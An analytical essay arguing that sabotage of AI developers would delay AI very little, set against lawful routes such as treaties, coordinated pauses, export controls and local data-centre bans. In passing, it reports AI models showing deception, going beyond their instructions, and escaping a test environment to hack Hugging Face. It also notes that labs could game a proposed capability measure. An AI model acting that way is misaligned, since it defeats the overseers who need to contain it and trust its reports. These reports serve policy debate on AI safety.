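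The formula assumes that new chips arrive in proportion to the surviving stock. But after a fire in one building, chip makers would still deliver everything customers had already ordered. The industry would then be short a fixed number of chips, which would become a smaller share of the stock as it grew. If the stock doubles every seven months, an industry that lost 5% of its chips would be about 15 days behind schedule at first and about eight days behind seven months later.

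This calculation measures a 16-day lag in the supply of chips, and AI capabilities need not fall behind by the same amount. Much of the shortage would fall on users outside frontier work, because the leading laboratories can usually outbid them. The company that had the fire could be much worse off than the average, because it would need a new building and electricity supply as well as chips. The formula also assumes that the supply of chips keeps growing, which is reasonable after an accident at one site.

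### If some researchers are lost

Yudkowsky's claim about losing 5% of AI research can be put in the same form. Suppose research speed is proportional to *Nᵃ*, where *N* is the number of researchers and *a* is less than one. With *a* = 0.5, doubling the workforce makes research about 41% faster. Removing 5% of the researchers multiplies the speed by √0.95, or about 0.975, so research slows by about 2.5%.

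| Power *a* | Fall in speed after losing 5% of researchers | Extra time on a one-year task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 6 days |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 9 days |
| 0.8 | 4.0% | 15 days |
| 1 | 5.0% | 19 days |

Yudkowsky wrote that the extra time would be less than 5%. This is true for any power below about 0.95, so his claim requires only slightly diminishing returns. The table also assumes that nobody replaces the missing researchers. If new recruits fill the gap after six months, the delay at a power of 0.5 is under five days. At the same power, losing one of 5,000 equally good researchers delays the field by less than an hour a year.

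There are good reasons to expect a power below one. Researchers duplicate each other's work, and some problems have to be solved in sequence. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper about when a crash programme could produce human-level AI, points out that money does little to speed up such problems. It also argues that progress is more robust to individual failures when there are several approaches to try in parallel.

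The value of 0.5 is only an assumption, though, and existing research does not settle it. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), estimates of the returns to research effort in AI come from a period when compute was also growing rapidly. Some of the progress attributed to better software in these estimates may have come from more chips. If so, researchers contributed less than the estimates suggest, and losing a few of them would matter less.

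*From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that productivity per researcher typically falls as a field matures. The computer industry, for example, needed more and more researchers to keep improving chips at a steady rate. Discoveries can become harder over time even if researchers working at the same time never get in each other's way, so falling productivity isn't quite evidence for a low power.

A more serious weakness is that the formula treats all researchers as equally good. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Research on eminent scientists who died early cannot rule this out, because it measured output by the number of articles.

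If AI systems do research, *N* has to include them too. *From AGI to ASI* argues that if these systems become as capable as people, a company could speed up research by adding compute. People would then make up a smaller share of the workforce, so losing 5% of them would remove less than 5% of the workforce.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

No frontier developer has closed, but OpenAI twice held back its work for safety reasons in 2026. Both cases give some idea of what rivals do when a leader stops.

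On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Its rivals kept introducing models. Two days later Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon to selected users. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that it scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's best released model. Google's next model took first place a month later, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Anthropic regained the lead in November.

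OpenAI itself released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*), only seven weeks after it had shelved the earlier flagship. It had kept releasing smaller models between its flagships (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

This sequence fits the idea that one company's absence delays the frontier only until the runner-up catches up. But it tests release dates rather than capability, since OpenAI had already built the model it shelved. OpenAI also kept its staff, chips and knowledge. Google and Anthropic had presumably been working on their models for months, so their releases do not show how they would have managed without OpenAI's earlier results. Anthropic was also already in the lead, so it is unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have been first at anything.

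The other case, in August, is a closer match because OpenAI stopped some of the training itself. In July its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached its "critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company acknowledged "delays to frontier research". Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

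Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training days after Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and that neither company was stopping altogether. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and within a week it had tied with Anthropic for first place in the rankings. Losing two weeks of some training evidently did not push OpenAI out of the lead. But OpenAI might have been clearly ahead without the pause, and a two-week delay to the whole frontier would be too small to see in the rankings.

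### Could a short delay still help?

Someone could accept all these figures and still think a short delay worthwhile, because it could give governments time to negotiate an agreement to limit AI. If the alternative is human extinction, even a slightly better chance of an agreement would be enormously valuable. This is the best objection to the claim that sabotage cannot *usefully* delay AI, and showing that the delay would be short does not refute it.

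Suppose a dangerous capability is 24 months away and governments have a 2% chance of reaching an agreement each month. Their chance of reaching one in time is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or 38.4%. A delay of half a month raises it to 39.0%. With everyone's lives at stake, an increase of 0.6 percentage points would matter.

But this assumes that the monthly chance stays at 2% after the attack. If the attack lowered it to 1.9%, the overall chance of an agreement would be only 37.5%, even with the extra half month. The attack would do more harm than good if it reduced the monthly chance by more than about a fiftieth, because the extra half month adds only about a fiftieth to the time available, while the political damage affects every month that remains.

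Nobody has measured how an attack would change the chance of an agreement. It could raise the chance by making governments take the danger more seriously, but it seems more likely to lower it, because an agreement would require AI companies and rival governments to let outsiders check what they were doing. After the attacks on its nuclear sites, Iran refused to discuss monitoring while it was under threat. AI companies that feared for their staff might be just as reluctant to tell outsiders where their machines were and who ran them.

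An attack would also harm people whose cooperation an agreement needs. Forlini reported that in August 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters it was important to start building tools for coordinating the pace of development "across labs and across countries". The following month Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). These statements are not binding, and competition may well prove stronger, but they are a better starting point for an agreement than talks between companies under attack and the people they blame for it.

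A few days can matter in diplomacy. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators took only eleven days in Moscow to finish the treaty that banned most nuclear tests. But they were building on about eight years of intermittent talks, so a delay of a few days at most points in that period would have achieved nothing. Near the end, when a few days could matter, violence against one of the parties could easily have wrecked the negotiations.

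The harm to people also lasts far longer than the delay. The industry can replace 1% of its chips in days, but deaths from an attack are permanent, and survivors may live with their injuries for decades. The political consequences can last as long. The war in Afghanistan that followed the September 11 attacks lasted almost twenty years.

Extra time is useful only if somebody uses it well. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing AI development means laboratories giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than accepting a fixed delay, according to Axios. During its two-week pause in August, OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and expanded its monitoring, which it expected to add roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. Engineers at a company that had just lost a building would instead spend those two weeks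 trying to replace it.

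## Does the argument also rule out lawful ways to slow AI?

The futility argument depends only on other developers being able to carry on, so it seems to apply whatever makes one of them stop. OpenAI's rivals kept working during its two-week pause in August, much as they would have if an accident had stopped it. A researcher who resigns can be replaced, and a company that one town turns away can build in another. Anyone who uses the argument against violence therefore has to explain why it doesn't also count against voluntary pauses, resignations and local bans on data centres. If it also rules these out, critics can fairly object that it proves too much.

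Yudkowsky accepts most of this. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he writes that banning a data centre from one state may keep that state's electricity cheaper for a while, but will not prevent a catastrophe. He was similarly unimpressed by a proposed national ban on new data centres, because it would not bind other countries. A provision added later would stop exports of AI chips to countries without similar rules.

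His position is consistent, but not everyone who opposes violence can hold it. Someone who calls sabotage futile and also urges one company to stop alone needs a further reason to favor the pause. A company that pauses can use the time to make its models safer and can offer to extend the pause if others join, neither of which is possible after a fire. These are reasons to expect a better outcome from a pause than from sabotage, but not a longer delay.

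### Hirschman's futility thesis

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman sorted two centuries of objections to social reform into three kinds. The perversity thesis is that a reform worsens the problem it is meant to solve, and the jeopardy thesis is that it endangers some earlier achievement. The futility thesis is that it will fail to "make a dent" (quoted in *Reactionary rhetoric*). For example, when European countries extended the vote to working men, the Italian theorists Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto argued that a small elite would go on ruling regardless of who voted.

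According to the New York Review of Books, Hirschman found all three objections mechanical, hyperbolic and often wrong. Futility arguments are especially tempting because they sound worldly. People who make them often mistake a tendency for a law of nature, or judge a reform before people have learned to use it. Futility arguments can also be self-fulfilling, since voters who think elections change nothing have little reason to organise.

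The perversity and futility theses are hard to reconcile, as Hirschman pointed out. The perversity thesis says that a reform will backfire, which requires society to respond strongly to it, whereas the futility thesis assumes that society will hardly respond at all. Opponents of anti-AI violence usually make both claims without contradiction, because they expect violence to have little effect on the pace of AI development but a large and harmful effect on politics. If laws were futile too, discrediting the people who ask for them would do no harm, so the usual case against violence assumes that lawful action can succeed.

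Hirschman's categories are easy to misuse, because recognising a familiar kind of argument doesn't refute it, and some efforts really are futile. According to the abstract of the book's Russian edition, reformers often use the same devices against conservatives, and the devices obstruct democratic debate whoever uses them. Hirschman, quoted in *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, an encyclopedia article about the book, advised assessing the risks of both action and inaction. For AI, that means asking what would make a particular measure fail. If sabotage fails, it is because other developers are free to continue, so a measure that takes away that freedom has to be judged separately.

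### When a rule covers everyone

Suppose again that four developers would reach some capability in months 10, 11, 13 and 17, and that a rule makes some of them stop work for a year. The capability arrives when the first developer reaches it, whether or not that developer had to pause.

| Who stops for a year | When the capability arrives | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | Month 11 | 1 month |
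| The two fastest | Month 13 | 3 months |
| The three fastest | Month 17 | 7 months |
| All four | Month 22 | 12 months |

The delay grows faster than the number of developers the rule covers. Covering the leader adds one month, while covering the last and slowest developer adds five. This is the main reply to the objection that the futility argument would also rule out lawful ways to slow AI. A universal rule applies to every substitute at once, including companies not yet founded, and it stays in force when a company changes its staff or plans.

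The table also shows that partial rules have some value. A rule that doesn't cover one developer gains roughly the time that developer needs to catch up, so its value depends mostly on how far behind the most advanced uncovered developer is.

### Yudkowsky's treaty and the nuclear precedent

Yudkowsky wants an international treaty to halt increases in general AI capability before anyone reaches superintelligence, and his organisation has published a draft. Under the treaty, governments would gather the expensive specialised chips that train and run large models into a limited number of data centres, and allow their use only under international supervision. This is conceivable because few companies can make the chips.

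He acknowledges that the treaty would ultimately rest on force, but says lawful force differs from private violence because it is predictable. People who know the law can avoid punishment by obeying it, and nobody has to guess who might attack them next. One commenter agreed that predictability matters but pointed out that states also use force capriciously. The distinction depends on how governments behave, so a treaty would need clear rules for inspection and appeal as well as the threat of force.

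He cites nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent. People in 1945 who expected the spread of nuclear weapons to lead to war spent years assembling a coalition, he writes. They did not attack the owners of uranium mines, because that would not have removed countries' incentives to build bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated despite their hostility, because neither expected to do well in a nuclear war.

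Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people once feared. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but nine have them now. Yudkowsky adds that limiting their spread did not take a world dictatorship or daily inspections of ordinary people. He says that for nearly everyone, a ban on spending billions of dollars to build an illegal data centre would be a very small addition to the law.

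But nine countries still have nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The world has survived these failures because none of these four countries has used a nuclear weapon in war. If, as Yudkowsky argues, one superintelligence anywhere would be enough to kill everyone, an AI treaty with the same record might still end in disaster. The precedent shows that rival states can slow the spread of a dangerous technology for decades, but not that they can prevent every exception.

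Countries also gave up less by renouncing nuclear weapons than they would by renouncing better AI. Nuclear weapons have no commercial use, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members help with civilian nuclear power. Better AI has obvious commercial uses, so an AI treaty would have to offer a similar benefit, perhaps access to the supervised data centres.

### Enforcement, and states that stay outside

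If diplomacy failed, Yudkowsky would have the treaty's members destroy an unauthorised data centre with conventional weapons. He predicts that even North Korea, his hard case, would not respond with nuclear weapons, because its leaders know how that would end. It is very risky to rely on one government's restraint in this way. He also stresses that leaders misread warnings, which he thinks contributed to the German invasion of Poland in 1939 and the Iraqi invasion of Kuwait in 1990. He concludes that the warnings must be blunt, though one could equally conclude that even a well-designed threat will sometimes fail.

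The attacks on nuclear programmes are also a discouraging precedent for using force to uphold an AI treaty. Iraq expanded its weapons programme after the attack on Osirak, and Iran stopped cooperating with inspectors after it was attacked in 2025. An AI treaty would depend on inspection at least as heavily, so each use of force could weaken it.

Another difficulty is that better methods reduce the number of chips a given capability requires. If that number halved every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,000 in five years, and a smuggler could hide 3,000 chips much more easily. Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2022 that if the most powerful developers all held back, weaker ones would still reach the same capability later, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. A limit on chips would therefore have to become stricter over time, or governments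 would have to restrict some research as well.

The current location of AI developers would help a treaty work. All seven developers at or near the frontier are in the United States or China, so two governments could bind them all. The best model from any other country scores far lower. An agreement between the two governments could therefore delay frontier development considerably even if no other country joined, though the delay would shrink as others caught up. The main difficulty would be persuading both governments to agree.

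### Grace's case that slowing AI is not futile

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace argued that people worried about extinction had dismissed the idea of slowing AI too quickly. She suspected that one reason was that they associated it with sabotage or terrorism, when it could just as well mean lobbying laboratories to agree on when to pause.

Her evidence is a list of valuable technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Early genetic engineers organised a moratorium on some of their own experiments and then wrote guidelines for resuming them. Hardly anyone has tried to clone people or edit human embryos, even in countries that might gain an advantage over competitors.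 A scientist in China who did edit embryos went to prison. The list also includes nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering and genetically modified food.

Grace concludes from these examples that economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people assume, and that countries can converge on caution without a treaty. She adds that progress often stalls even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

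Some of Grace's examples are better than others. Fracking arguably supports the other side, since France's 2011 ban did not stop American companies from using it to make the United States the world's largest oil producer. Human cloning is a much better example because almost every country avoided it, but few people wanted to buy it and no army needed it. None of the technologies on the list combined strong commercial demand with military rivalry to the degree that AI does. The examples refute the sweeping claim that no valuable technology can be slowed, but they are weaker evidence about how hard it would be to slow AI.

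She also disputes the idea that developers are trapped in an arms race. In her simplest model, two players each choose whether to build AI. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. If both build, nobody gains an advantage. But if anyone builds, there is also a probability *p* that everyone loses ten units in a catastrophe instead. A player who builds alone can then expect

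9 × (1 − *p*) − 11 × *p* = 9 − 20*p*

units. A player who stays out while the other builds loses ten units in any case, whereas one who also builds can expect to lose 1 + 10*p*. With *p* at 50%, building alone costs one unit on average, so each player should stay out if the other does. If the other builds, joining in costs six units and staying out costs ten, so it is better to build. The players' best choice is to do whatever the other does, which gives them a reason to talk.

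In this model, building is always better when *p* is below 45% and never better when it is above 90%. Grace says the numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%, which is within the 5% to 10% range she gives for the median AI researcher's estimate of extinction risk. So people who disagree about the danger may face different incentives. An executive who thinks the risk is negligible has good reason to race, and no reason to believe that a more worried rival will stop.

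Grace's most useful criticism is that people tend to treat every finite quantity as zero or infinity. They assume that a delay is worthless if it can't last forever, and that a regulation is useless if it misses one project. Yudkowsky comes close to this when he dismisses "slightly more time". Grace thinks even a couple of years could be valuable, because public opinion and relations between countries can change a lot in that time. Her guess that convincing the ten most relevant laboratory leaders would slow AI considerably is weaker, and she says she has little evidence for it.

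### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has tightened and relaxed the rules several times. The restrictions appear to have hurt Chinese AI developers. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. China has abundant energy, but its leading chip designer makes far fewer and less energy-efficient chips than its American counterpart.

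A fourteenfold difference in capacity equals almost three years of growth at 2.6-fold a year, the rate at which the world's total grew in the year to November 2026. Yet the best Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The comparison is rough, because the fourteenfold difference is between two sites rather than two countries, and Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. They have probably made up much of the difference by learning from American results and using their chips more efficiently.

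Nobody knows how wide the capability gap would have been without the controls. But as long as American companies lead, holding back Chinese ones does not delay the date when a capability is first reached. The controls can, however, make a later American pause more effective, because the most advanced developer outside the pause would be further behind. They could also make a treaty harder to negotiate, since China may see them as an attempt to win the race rather than to slow it.

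### Local opposition to data centres

American communities have blocked or delayed a lot of data center construction. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition disrupted in the first three months of 2026. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833, and legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums. Maine came within one House vote of adopting a moratorium.

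Data Center Watch called this a structural shift rather than a temporary spike. In the second quarter, 45 projects worth $68 billion were blocked or delayed, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*. That is about half the first quarter's total, but well above the 2025 average of $39 billion a quarter. By September some governments were acting before developers had proposed a project. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) links to announcements of a statewide moratorium on the largest new data centres in New York and a temporary pause in Cleveland.

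Construction grew anyway. In August, Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Capex Grows in U.S., But Some Cracks Start to Appear* reported that actual and planned spending on American data centres was still surging. In October the company found that construction starts were "still soaring" despite the delays and moratoriums. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) cites a forecast that data centre investment will reach $32 trillion by 2050.

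Developers seem to be building elsewhere, as the futility argument implies, but the data are too coarse to confirm this. They combine cancelled projects with delayed ones, which may yet go ahead, and include ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. A project's announced value also covers several years of spending, so it isn't comparable with a year's investment. Spending might also have grown even faster without the opposition. Vincent (2026), in *Reports*, describes demand and capital accelerating while community resistance and shortages of power and workers constrain the industry.

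Most of these campaigners object to the noise and to the demands on local water and electricity. A town that keeps a data centre out avoids those problems even if the developer builds it 200 miles away, so a ban can fully succeed as local policy while doing nothing to slow AI.

### Limits for several developers together

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers hold back together. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity to compare how capable their models are. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. If the pieces that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the model's loss is

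*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

and its perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options, so a lower number is better. Each company would commit not to cross an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the broader case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. But they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People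 must remain in control of the future*, thinks the principles amount to saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if the required safeguards are demanding, but about right if each company decides for itself when it has met them.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate, but thought the measure had serious drawbacks. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the reinforcement learning that teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. Companies could therefore stay under the limit while their models became much more capable, and would have a reason to put more effort into the unmeasured stage. They could also easily game the measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares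 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, was more welcoming and noted that OpenAI had put itself at a real disadvantage by publishing its figures, since they show competitors where it stands. He quotes one reaction that perplexity is at least a better basis for pacing than compute, because much of the recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

Even a perfect measure would bind only the companies that adopted it. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped at some level and Google did not, the delay might be a few weeks. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic is a promising start because each disclosed something valuable to the other, but neither has committed to a specific limit yet.

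A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 12 November would cover more companies. Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings about the danger. The defendants are the five American developers at or near the frontier, so even a complete victory would leave Moonshot AI and Z.AI free to continue. The case may well fail, because blocking an entire field of research would be an extraordinary use of consumer law.

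### "Someone else would build it"

People who build AI also use the futility argument as an excuse for not resigning. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, hears of a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and probably work faster. Someone who judges actions only by their results should tell George to accept. Williams thought this overlooked the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves, since George would be the one making the weapons. Similarly, under criminal law, a getaway driver is guilty even if the gang had three other drivers available.

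Replaceability does weaken one reason for resigning. A researcher who leaves to delay AI will delay it very little, and might do more good by staying and arguing for caution. But someone who defends staying by saying "better me than somebody careless" is claiming to be hard to replace in at least one respect, and should be able to point to decisions that went differently because of them. If being replaceable removes a researcher's blame, it also removes their credit. When another laboratory would have made the same discovery a month later, the discoverers can claim credit only for the lives saved in that month.

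When others could do a person's work, that person's choice changes the outcome less, but they are still responsible for the work they do. That responsibility is a reason to criticize them, and perhaps to hold them legally liable, but it doesn't give anyone permission to hurt them.

The excuse that someone else would do the work is weakest when many people could refuse together, since each is replaceable only because the others are willing to do it. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to resign together and the board gave in within days, whereas a threat from one employee would probably have changed nothing.
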